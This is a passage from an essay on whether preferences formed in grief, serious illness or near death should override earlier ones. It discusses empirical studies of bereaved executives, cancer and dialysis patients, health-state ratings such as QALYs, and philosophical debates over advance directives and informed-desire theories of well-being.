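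| Capital spending, share of assets | 6.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Acquisitions per year | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

In all three rows, the bereaved managers became more cautious while the others hardly changed. The companies' caution seemed to last for at least three years. But among the 144 pairs of companies with data for that long, those with bereaved chief executives started out spending more than their matches (6.8 against 5.4 per cent of assets) and ended at about the same level, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

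A company's prospects don't affect whether its chief executive's mother dies, so the design isolates the effect of the death fairly well. Why the death had that effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues favour anxiety and tested several other explanations. Few of the fund managers' families sold a parent's house after the death, so prolonged distraction of that kind was rare. Inheritances were probably small beside the chief executives' pay, and larger inheritances weren't associated with larger effects. The chief executives gave no fewer press interviews and held no fewer conference calls with investors, which counts against a general loss of energy.

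The explanation closest to the lawyer's case is that the managers had decided to spend more time with their families. Liu and colleagues reasoned that, if so, parents of young children would change most, but found that they didn't. This is a weak test, because the average chief executive in the sample was 54, and a man of that age might want more time with his wife, his grown-up children or his surviving parent.

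The managers' caution does not look like wisdom either. Their funds' returns, adjusted for market risks, fell by about 3.5 percentage points in the year after the death. *Cost of Bereavement* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the poor results to reduced cognitive ability, while the later version emphasises anxiety. Neither version measured the managers' thinking or feelings. A person can also become more cautious with shareholders' money without changing what she wants from her own life.

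Liu and Aaker (2007) found a different effect in younger people. In *Do you look to the future or focus on today?*, they report that young adults who had lost a loved one to cancer favoured the long-term future over short-term interests. They suggest that such a death makes a young person's own future more vivid and concrete. If the death had simply made life seem short, we would expect nearly the opposite. This could be a case of the evidential reading, in which a student starts saving because she has finally pictured herself at seventy. But researchers can't randomly assign bereavement, so the bereaved students may have differed from the others in other ways.

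### Sudden and expected deaths

When a death is expected, some of the change may come before it. Liu and colleagues started their main window for the funds two months before the parent died because most deaths are expected. Managers were already more cautious on average across the four months around the death. Some of the Rochester spouses may also have begun to change before they first filled in the questionnaire.

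Liu and colleagues predicted that sudden deaths would have larger effects because they are more of a shock. Obituaries gave a usable cause of death for only 60 of the chief executives' parents, 16 of whom had died unexpectedly. The estimated falls in investment were larger after those 16 deaths, but with so few cases the difference is uncertain. They then classed deaths at the youngest ages as unexpected, which gave them much larger samples and broadly the same result. But this method would count a father's death at 70 after two years of cancer as unexpected. His death might also affect his daughter more because it makes her wonder about her own seventies.

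The business school INSEAD (2019) describes research on chief executives after a fellow director died. Immediately after the death, they tended to be less committed to expanding the company. A colleague's death brings no inheritance and no widowed parent to look after, so it changes less of the survivor's situation. The effects were again stronger when the death was sudden. The proposed explanation was that healthy executives identify more with someone who had shown no sign of illness.

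If bereavement changes people's values because they identify with the person who died, a sudden death may affect them partly as evidence about themselves. That evidence is easy to overrate. A colleague's fatal stroke at 55 barely changes anyone else's life expectancy, though it may remind a man that he has never made a will. By contrast, a woman whose husband is dying slowly can ask him what he hopes she will do and think about it before he dies. Her plans may be better considered, unless nursing him leaves her too exhausted to think beyond the next week.

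### Grief and the timing of decisions

Grief usually eases over months, though unevenly, and a birthday or an anniversary can bring it back. *Spousal Loss, Depressive Symptoms, and Religious Involvement* (2026) found that recently widowed people had many more depressive symptoms, and that these declined gradually. Religious involvement lessened the initial effect but did not clearly speed up recovery. *Risk of mental health conditions in bereavement* cites American insurance records in which almost one in five people who had cared for a partner with cancer received a new mental health diagnosis in the year after the death.

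Grief can temporarily affect professional judgement. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How grief at work impacts CEOs (and their management forecasts)*, chief executives' financial forecasts became biased after a colleague died and recovered in about a year. Liu and colleagues found that bereaved chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, perhaps because directors saw the problem as temporary or felt sorry for them.

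A widow's answer in the second month is weak evidence about what she will want in the third year. A bereaved lawyer who wants to resign soon after the funeral would do better to ask for six months' leave, and she could rent out her house before deciding whether to sell it. A friend who wants to know what she really prefers should ask more than once, months apart, because an answer that stays the same as her grief eases is less likely to be a product of it.

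Working out what a death means can take longer than twelve months. *Meaning-making in home-based end-of-life care* reports interviews with five women who had nursed their husbands at home, one to two years after the deaths and again about two years later. At first they talked about their marriages, the experience of caring and their views on life and death. In the later interviews, they talked more about the family members who had stayed until the end and their lasting bond with their husbands. Five women are too few to show how common such later changes are.

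Waiting also has drawbacks. The mortgage falls due, and the job with shorter hours goes to someone else. The mother is least able to judge how much time to give her children in the months when their need for her is greatest. Over a longer wait, she will also adapt to whatever she does while waiting, so her answer after three years in the office will partly reflect those years. Grief can also be informative. If she misses her husband more than she had imagined, she has learned something about how much the marriage mattered to her, even if she is in no state to decide whether to sell the house.

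The advice to wait works worst for the minority whose grief doesn't ease. Doctors can diagnose prolonged grief disorder when intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with the death, still disrupts someone's life after six months (World Health Organization criteria) or a year (American Psychiatric Association criteria). Treatment may change what someone with the disorder wants, which is a reason to offer it before an irreversible decision. But if a widow has been grieving for four years and still wants to move to the town where her husband is buried, her family can't keep telling her to wait until she feels better.

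## Treatment choices and the ratings of healthy and ill people

Doctors can't always wait for a frightened or grieving patient's preferences to settle. Chemotherapy may have to start within weeks, and someone whose heart has stopped needs a decision at once. Hospitals and health services have therefore had to choose between what people want when well and what they want when ill.

### Chemotherapy for a small chance of cure

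In a 1990 study in the *British Medical Journal*, the oncologist Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people the smallest chance of cure for which they would accept intensive chemotherapy with severe side effects. They surveyed patients with newly diagnosed cancer, a matched group of people without cancer, and doctors and nurses. The typical patient would accept the treatment for a 1 per cent chance of cure, while the typical person without cancer wanted 50 per cent. Cancer nurses also wanted 50 per cent, general practitioners 25 and medical oncologists 10.

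The nurses saw what chemotherapy did to people every working day, and they still wanted a chance of benefit fifty times higher than the patients did. Better information about the treatment therefore can't explain why the patients were so willing to accept it. The patients differed in having the disease. Refusing treatment might mean dying of it, whereas the nurses were only imagining that they had cancer.

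A patient who accepts such odds may have realised how much she wants to live, which would fit the evidential reading. She may also be terrified, or unwilling to let her family think she has given up. The survey can't separate these motives. Some patients may have meant only that they would take any chance at all, without weighing one chance in a hundred against months of sickness.

Slevin's patients kept striving when they faced death, but other patients better fit the common belief that people then often stop striving and look for peace. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports that between 32 and 43 per cent of frail older people rated extending life as important at each interview, while between 68 and 89 per cent said the same of comfort, independence and three other priorities. Two people close to death may therefore want opposite things from their doctors,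 for example a woman of 50 with a new diagnosis and a woman of 88 just home from hospital.

The answer also depends on whether patients are judging their present condition or an imagined one. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a research review, most older people with several chronic illnesses would accept resuscitation, a ventilator or continued dialysis in their present condition. Fewer would accept them if they became terminally ill or dependent on others. Some of the people who say they would refuse treatment in those conditions will later be in them. If they react as Slevin's patients did, many will then want the treatment.

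### How long treatment wishes last

In 2014 Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people about their preferences for end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people's preferences were generally more stable than those of older people without serious illness.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and came to a different conclusion. In ten of these studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues argue that the earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that had asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who had changed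 their minds was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

This pattern arises partly because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once. Suppose every patient has a 10 per cent chance of giving a new answer each time she is asked again. After two interviews, 10 per cent will have changed their answer. After seven, the largest number in these studies, 47 per cent will have, although their wishes are no less settled. However, a few of the studies counted patients who dropped out as unchanged, which would hide some real changes. The two reviews may conflict less than they seem to, because most patients give the same answer when asked again, but many will change it at least once over a long illness.

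Why patients change their minds matters more than how often. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. A doctor should correct that misunderstanding before acting on the new wish. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to shift towards wanting to die at home, and they may have learned something from their stay. Patients who felt hopeless tended to put quality of life ahead of living longer. That preference is harder to judge, because hopelessness can be a symptom of treatable depression or a fair assessment of the situation.

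The evidence is mixed on whether people's values last longer than their preferences for particular treatments. Among the frail older people, the importance of extending life stayed the same for only 61 per cent, while each of the other priorities stayed the same for at least 80 per cent. So a doctor could probably rely for longer on a patient's statement that comfort matters than on one about prolonging life. But Murali and colleagues found that patients changed their broad goals of care about as often as their preferences for specific treatments.

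### The will to live in dying patients

A dying person's will to live can change over much shorter intervals. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The typical change was less than 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But the patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days.

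The patients' will to live was therefore fairly steady most of the time, with occasional large swings. Using each patient's largest change exaggerates the instability, since one careless mark can produce it. But these changes averaged two-thirds of the scale, which is too large to attribute to carelessness. Only 29 per cent of the patients admitted to the unit took part. The others were too ill or confused or did not agree to, so the sickest patients may have fluctuated more.

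Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being were the best predictors of the will to live, and their relative importance changed as death approached. Doctors can often relieve breathlessness and anxiety, so a woman who says during a bad night that she wants to die may feel differently once she can breathe. A doctor who receives a request for help in dying therefore has good reason to treat the symptoms and ask again on another day. But if the patient gives the same answer on most days, her occasional changes of mind are no reason to disregard it.

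(A rating of the will to live isn't quite a preference, because it doesn't rank any options. A patient could mark 20 out of 100 in the morning and still choose antibiotics for an infection that afternoon.)

### Putting a number on a state of health

Health services have to compare treatments with very different benefits, such as a hip replacement and a drug that gives cancer patients four more months. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. How much less depends on how bad people think the condition is, so researchers need a way to measure that.

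In the time trade-off, a researcher describes a condition and asks someone to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. The person compares this with a shorter life in full health. If they find eight healthy years exactly as good as ten years with a bowel disease, the disease has a value of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and five years with it count as 4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

Some people would rather die at once than live in the worst health conditions, but the ordinary time trade-off task can't assign a value to this preference. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a version that adds a period of full health before the illness, which gives people extra years to trade away and allows values below zero. Among their 121 participants, average values ranged from 0.946 for a mild condition to −0.104 for a severe one.

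In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, Rencz, Stalmeier and colleagues (2019) used the ordinary task to compare 206 Hungarian patients with 221 other people recruited on a university campus in Budapest. Crohn's disease causes inflammation of the gut, and some patients also develop fistulas, painful abnormal channels near the anus. Everyone valued the same written descriptions.

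| Condition | Patients | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Mild bowel disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild disease with active fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe bowel disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe disease with active fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Patients and the public agreed about the mild conditions, but patients gave the severe ones higher values. About 28 per cent of patients would not give up any time to escape the worst condition, compared with 9 per cent of the public. The higher values could mean that severe Crohn's disease is more bearable than healthy people think, or that patients have become less willing to part with years of life, whatever they think of the illness. Slevin's results suggest that patients do become less willing, and the time trade-off can't distinguish between the two explanations.

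Patients and the general public also differed less in their experience of Crohn's disease than those labels suggest. About three-quarters of the patients were in remission, so many rated severe disease from memory or imagination. Among the general public, 69 per cent had never heard of Crohn's disease, but those with an affected relative or acquaintance gave values about 0.11 higher than the rest.

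### Response shift

A patient may rate her life highly because it is good, or because illness has changed what her ratings mean. Researchers call the second response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than they had before it, although they said in interviews that it had helped. They had presumably become better at noticing their own dogmatism.

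Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a working definition in 1999 that later researchers have built on. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* sets out its three parts:

- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rated her chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain at 5.
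- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the different parts of life matter to the person's overall rating.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what she takes the question to be about.

Suppose the lawyer rated her quality of life at 7 out of 10 both before her heart attack and a year later. She may now count any day without chest pain as a good one, or care more about evenings at home and less about promotion. She may also have come to think of quality of life as peace of mind instead of success. Only caring more about evenings at home and less about promotion is plainly a change in her values, and it can't be inferred from the rating alone.

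*Response shifting* combined 14 studies in which researchers interviewed patients about their answers. Some patients had changed their priorities to make up for what illness had taken from them, and others said that the effects of treatment had forced the change. Patients whose priorities changed often also changed what they meant by health or quality of life, so in practice researchers may be unable to tell how much of a higher rating comes from changed values.

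### The dialysis study

People whose kidneys have failed usually need dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood three times a week for about three hours each time. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The patients might have adapted better than healthy people expected, or exaggerated how well they were doing, to themselves or to their doctors.

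For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 hemodialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random moments as participants went about their lives, and participants rated how they had been feeling just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This avoided asking patients to sum up a whole week, which might have led them to try to sound brave.

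The patients' average mood was fairly pleasant, at 0.70, and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the healthy participants imagined being on dialysis for at least a year, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, which means they expected to be unhappy on balance.

These results favour real adaptation and mistaken forecasts over exaggeration. The patients' memories of the week matched their recorded moods, while healthy people remembered their moods as slightly worse than they were. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so dialysis may lower mood a little. All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and for over three years on average, so the study can't show how they felt in the first weeks, when someone might have to decide whether to start.

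Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who refused reported a similar average mood (0.74) on a questionnaire. The study did not include people who had died or given up dialysis, and they may have found the treatment harder to bear.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out recalibration either. A patient used to feeling unwell might call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubted this explanation because in related research the gap between patients and healthy people was larger on scales with clearly defined points. But *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes surgical patients who reported less improvement than they had expected. Their ratings can't show whether they forecast badly or recovered and then judged themselves by higher standards.

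The patients also made a forecasting error. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, well above what healthy people experienced. Each group described its own life fairly well and misjudged the other's. This is evidence that living with a condition teaches people what it is like, but not that illness improves their judgment in general. A dialysis patient's opinion therefore deserves extra weight on the subject of dialysis, but perhaps not on how a healthy person should live.

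Riis and colleagues also point out that people care about things other than mood, such as achievement and identity. A pilot who loses her licence because of kidney disease might be as cheerful as ever and still correctly say that her life has gone worse by her own standards.

### Whose ratings health agencies use

Many agencies use ratings from the general public, which may seem odd since patients know more about their conditions. An American expert group, the Washington Panel on Cost-effectiveness in Health and Medicine, recommended this in 1996 for decisions about allocating resources. By contrast, *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) quotes Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency as preferring ratings from people who have the condition.

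Helgesson and colleagues collected the arguments on both sides from 82 articles. Supporters of public ratings often argue that taxpayers fund the system and should decide how it spends their money. Others compare public healthcare to insurance, which people buy before they know what will happen to them. On this view, the relevant preferences are the ones people have while any illness is still possible. Some add that the general public is more impartial than patients, who have an interest in making their own illness look important.

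Supporters of patients' ratings reply that a short written description can't convey what an illness is like. Healthy people tend to focus on what they would lose, overlook the parts of life that would stay the same, and underestimate how well they would adapt. They may also be prejudiced against disabled people. Patients usually rate their conditions higher than the public does, so self-interest doesn't seem to distort their answers, at least when a treatment would improve their health.

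The two sides also disagree about adaptation. In 2002 Paul Menzel and colleagues distinguished several kinds, including new skills, new activities, lowered expectations and denial. A paralysed cyclist who takes up a wheelchair sport has found another way to enjoy exercise, so it would be strange to ignore her high rating. A patient's rating is less reliable if she has forgotten what it is like to be well or can't admit how ill she is. Philosophers discuss similar cases as adaptive preferences. A time trade-off gives a single number, and researchers can't tell from it which kind of adaptation affected the rating.

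Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are the more accurate source overall, and that arguments about taxpayers are irrelevant to accuracy because they concern who should decide. This distinction is right, and it is useful because a country could let patients say how bad each illness is and let voters decide how to share the budget. But the two questions are harder to separate if a health state's value is simply what people would trade to avoid it. Then patients and healthy taxpayers may both report their preferences accurately, and someone still has to choose whose preferences to use.

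Patients as a group don't clearly gain from using either their own ratings or the public's. The public's lower rating of life on dialysis makes curing the disease look more worthwhile and keeping patients alive look less so. With the ratings from 1978, keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years produces 5.6 QALYs by the patients' figure and 3.9 by the public's. A cure that spares someone ten years of dialysis produces 4.4 by the patients' figure and 6.1 by the public's.

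*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates the question of whom to ask from what they should rate, which allows a possible compromise. Researchers could ask a sample of the general public to rate their own current health, so that everyone has experience of what they are rating and ordinary taxpayers are still represented. The sample would have to be very large to include enough people with the rarest and most severe conditions.

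### The new British ratings

In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) still relies on the public's ratings to judge whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. When it consulted on new ratings in 2026, NICE explained that its manuals call for the preferences of a representative sample of the British public, measured by a method that makes people choose between options. The existing ratings came from interviews in the early 1990s. NICE thought they were unlikely to reflect what people care about now, because the population, healthcare and public awareness of health have changed.

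The replacement ratings are reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026). A representative sample of adults valued 102 health states in time trade-off interviews. The states were described using a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new ratings, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association.

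OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary by health economists, compares the two sets. The public now gives relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care. Changes in the questionnaire and the interviews may explain some of this difference, but healthy people's preferences may also have shifted over thirty years. An agency that relies on those preferences has to decide how often to survey people again.

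The new ratings are higher on average, especially for mild and moderate conditions, so each extra year of life tends to count for more and treatments have less room to improve quality of life. Lamb expects this to make life-extending treatments look better value, and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines that improve life without lengthening it.

Yet when researchers ask people how the health service should treat patients near the end of life, many put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. OHE explains that the ratings come from questions about a person's own health, while these surveys use questions about priorities for society. A healthy woman might give up very little of her own life to avoid pain and still want hospices funded before expensive cancer drugs. So an agency that wants to follow the public must also decide whether to ask people as possible patients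 or as citizens.

### Dworkin and the happy patient with dementia

Average ratings help set budgets, but they can't settle what to do for a particular patient who no longer wants what she once asked for. The best-known philosophical dispute about this concerns dementia.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day, and opened her detective novels at random. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when her mind was clear, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He also supposes that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

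Dworkin thinks that doctors should follow the directive, even though Margo is enjoying her life. One of his arguments is that we respect people's autonomy, even when they choose foolishly, because this lets them shape their lives according to their own character and values. Margo can no longer do that, so her present wishes don't have the authority of an autonomous choice. Her earlier decision still does, because she didn't replace it while she was capable.

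Dworkin's other argument is about what is good for her. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a good meal, from critical interests in having the kind of life one thinks worthwhile. A woman who prized her independence and intellect might think that ten years of contented confusion would spoil the life she had made. He holds that she still has this critical interest after forgetting it, much as we can wrong someone by breaking a promise she no longer remembers.

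The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier self too much power. Many people don't plan their lives as a coherent whole, and care more about their experiences than Dworkin assumes. Someone who signs a directive may also know little about dementia and imagine it as constant misery. Dresser wants doctors and courts to consider the patient as she is now. She can still suffer or enjoy herself, and she can't understand the principles for which she would be left to die.

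The dialysis study supports Dresser's point about ignorance, since healthy people badly misjudged how a serious condition would feel. But it doesn't fully answer Dworkin. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be wretched, she was wrong about the facts, and her directive carries much less weight. But she may have written that she didn't want to live with severe dementia even if she were happy, in which case her being happy doesn't show that she was mistaken. Directives would be easier to interpret if people gave their reasons as well as their instructions.

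In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that Dworkin had set the standard for autonomy too high. On her account, a person can have values without grasping her life as a whole. She need only think some things are worth wanting, believe it would be a mistake to stop caring about them, and connect them with her sense of self-worth. Jaworska describes a man with Alzheimer's, Dr B, who took pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the activities at his day centre as "filler". He knew the research mattered to him, although he couldn't have organised it himself.

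Jaworska thinks carers should help such patients live by the values they still have, even when those values conflict with an old directive. This seems right for someone like Dr B. It may not apply to Margo if she has only passing likes and dislikes. A carer who wants to keep a patient alive could easily mistake these for values.

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to act on Dworkin's view. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on her earlier written request for euthanasia. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, if they meet the law's other conditions. Honoring a patient's earlier refusal of antibiotics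 requires less of a doctor than euthanasia does, but both depend on treating the earlier decision as still hers.

### When a clear-headed patient changes her mind

Suppose the lawyer signed a directive at forty refusing a ventilator under any circumstances. Now she has severe pneumonia, and her doctor says three days on a ventilator would probably save her. She remembers the directive, says she had been picturing months on a machine, and asks for the treatment.

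Unlike Margo, she can understand her earlier reasons and explain why she now rejects them. Dworkin would let her reverse the directive, because he thinks it stands only when the patient can no longer make a new decision. Jaworska and Dresser would also listen to her. So Dworkin's defence of the earlier self can't justify overruling people who change their minds near death while still competent.

The law reaches the same result. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an advance refusal applies only when the patient lacks the capacity to decide about the treatment. While she has that capacity, she can withdraw the refusal at any time, and she needn't do so in writing. It also stops applying if she has since acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that circumstances she didn't foresee would have changed her decision.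 American laws vary, but they generally let a capable patient revoke her directive, and some states allow this whatever her mental condition.

These rules apply whether or not a person is near death. The lawyer could have revoked her directive just as easily at forty-one, when she was healthy, and without a good reason. She has the final say in law because she is capable of deciding, whether or not illness has shown her what she really wants.

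The difficult cases fall between the lawyer's and Margo's. Infection, lack of oxygen and strong painkillers can all confuse a dying patient, sometimes for only a few hours. If the lawyer pulls at her oxygen mask while delirious, she hasn't necessarily decided to refuse treatment. Doctors can treat the cause where possible and ask her again when she is lucid. If they can't wait, they have to rely on the directive, what her family can tell them or, as some researchers have proposed, software that predicts patients' wishes.

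Murali and colleagues recommend using advance care planning to prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, because documents written earlier so often stop matching what patients want. In one study, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die, and in another, having a plan made no difference. The recommendation is sensible for patients who will still be able to speak for themselves. Someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's can't postpone the decision in the same way, and it would help her family to know whether she would want them to follow her directive even if she later seemed happy.

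## Philosophical tests of which preferences carry authority

The law lets a capable patient change her mind without showing that her new preference is better than the old one. That settles what her doctors may do, but it doesn't help the lawyer in her hospital bed, who is free to resign and wants to know whether she would be right to. Philosophers have proposed several ways to rank a person's preferences.

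### What she would want if she were fully informed

The simplest theory is that whatever a person wants is good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the counterexample of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would fail. Many philosophers therefore appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were fully informed. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick described a person whose desires rest on "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what she would be getting. The emotional forecast matters because a woman can know how many hours partners at a firm work and still have no idea how the eighth year of those hours feels.

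By this standard, the lawyer's answer in hospital is better informed in some ways than the one she gave at forty, and less informed in others. She now knows how it feels to think she may not see her children grow up. But she may find it hard to remember the pleasure of winning a difficult case, or to foresee being bored in an easier job. Coming close to death adds weight to her answer only where it improves the forecast, so this theory supports the evidential reading.

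A person's fully informed self might have tastes that don't suit her actual self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That doesn't make theorems good for the labourer. Peter Railton added a step in 1986 to address this problem. On his theory, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. The fully informed self is like an adviser who knows her and her future completely. The lawyer's adviser would know how long she has left without having to be frightened by it, and might advise her to go back to work if she has forty years.

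Shemmer objects that this adviser needs some standard for deciding what to wish for the lawyer. Assuming goodwill would be circular, since goodwill means wanting what is good for the lawyer, which the theory was meant to define. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion when the facts permit but don't require it. The actual person might have no good reason to convert too. A change in priorities after a heart attack could be similar. If both rankings of work and family are reasonable given all the facts, full information won't settle which one to follow.

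David Lewis required only that a person imagine the options fully and accurately, not that she have complete knowledge. His theory may be the most favourable to preferences formed near death. The lawyer always knew that her children would grow up and leave, but perhaps she had never imagined it until she was in hospital. However, imagination can be vivid without being accurate, and a frightened woman may picture her funeral in detail but hardly imagine her retirement.

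David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should correct those desires. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's good depends on what she wants, there seems to be nothing for the corrected desires to be more accurate about. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing. He compares the correction to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates and try the flavours in different orders. The organisers can set this up without knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win.

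This reply is convincing, but it also limits the case against the hospital answer. It gives a reason to correct a mistaken understanding of the options, so fear counts against her answer only if it distorts her understanding of them. Anyone who thinks she must also be calm needs a further argument.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test that people could partly carry out on themselves. He called a desire rational if it would survive when the person reasoned soundly and repeatedly brought all the relevant available facts vividly to mind. He named this procedure cognitive psychotherapy and meant it to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells the person what she ought to want. Brandt expected it to weaken desires left over from accidental associations in childhood. For example, a rich man who grew up poor might find it easier to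 spend money after often reminding himself how much he has.

The certainty of death is a relevant fact for someone who keeps putting off time with her family. If the lawyer had never thought about it vividly, her preference for the partnership had not passed Brandt's test. But her hospital answer hasn't passed it either, because the test requires vivid awareness of every relevant fact. A week after the heart attack, the possibility of dying is vivid to her, but she may know only abstractly that she is likely to live for decades.

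Repeatedly thinking about death can help separate the effect of knowing that one will die from the effect of fear, because a frightening thought often becomes less frightening with repetition. If the lawyer can then think about dying fairly calmly and still puts her family first, fear is no longer a good explanation of her preference. The studies that had students write about death for six days used something like a small part of Brandt's procedure. In the larger study, the writing hardly changed the goals of students of average openness.

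*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confused conditioning with reasoning, and that his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational. This is a serious problem when the fact is death. A man who told himself every morning that everyone he knows will be dead in a century might lose interest in his garden and his friends. Brandt would have to call those interests irrational, even though the man has discovered nothing wrong with them. It therefore seems safer to give a preference some credit for surviving thoughts of death than to treat its fading as proof against it.

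### Whether anyone could know every life

Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To know what each possible life would be like, an ideal adviser would have to experience it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways of doing this. The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way someone who had never been kissed would. Or her memory could be erased after each life, but then her separate judgements may contradict one another.

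The order of experiences also matters in ordinary lives. Suppose one woman has a heart attack at 25 and then spends fifteen years building a legal practice. She may treasure the work because illness nearly deprived her of it. Another woman builds the practice first, has the heart attack at 40, and resents the evenings she gave up for it. They have had much the same experiences but reached opposite conclusions, and neither order is correct. The second woman also cannot go back to judging her career as someone who has never nearly died.

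Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains her version with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity. Only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate either life. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own to base the choice on.

Rosati also doubted that people have reason to care what such an adviser wants. Someone with no empathy may be unmoved to hear that a more empathetic version of herself would behave better. Rosati thought that people's good must connect with what they care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", when they know the available facts and aren't in emotional distress. The lawyer's first week in hospital wouldn't meet those conditions, and the first months of widowhood often wouldn't either.

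Defenders of full-information theories have several replies:

- Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis from 1997, treats a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If she would like to be more sympathetic, then she already has a reason to listen to a more sympathetic adviser.
- Norlin argues that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Her objections also don't apply to a theory that requires a person to know only as much as she is capable of knowing.
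- *Against utilitarianism* suggests allowing the adviser to make mistakes. It also describes a proposal by Stephen Campbell to compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise.

These replies seem good enough for the lawyer's purposes. She is comparing two jobs, not every life she might have led, and she has some experience of both work and family. But a less demanding theory may not always give a single answer. If equally well-informed versions of her disagree, perhaps neither life is better for her.

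### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

Even a well-informed preference may have a suspect origin. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made Aesop's fox the standard example of an adaptive preference. The fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Colburn argues that the problem is covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of the fox's preference is one he can't be aware of. If he admitted that he disliked the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, the dislike would lose its basis. Unconscious change can't itself be the problem, because people usually become hungry or sleepy without deciding to. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which someone recognises what she can't have and deliberately learns to want something else.

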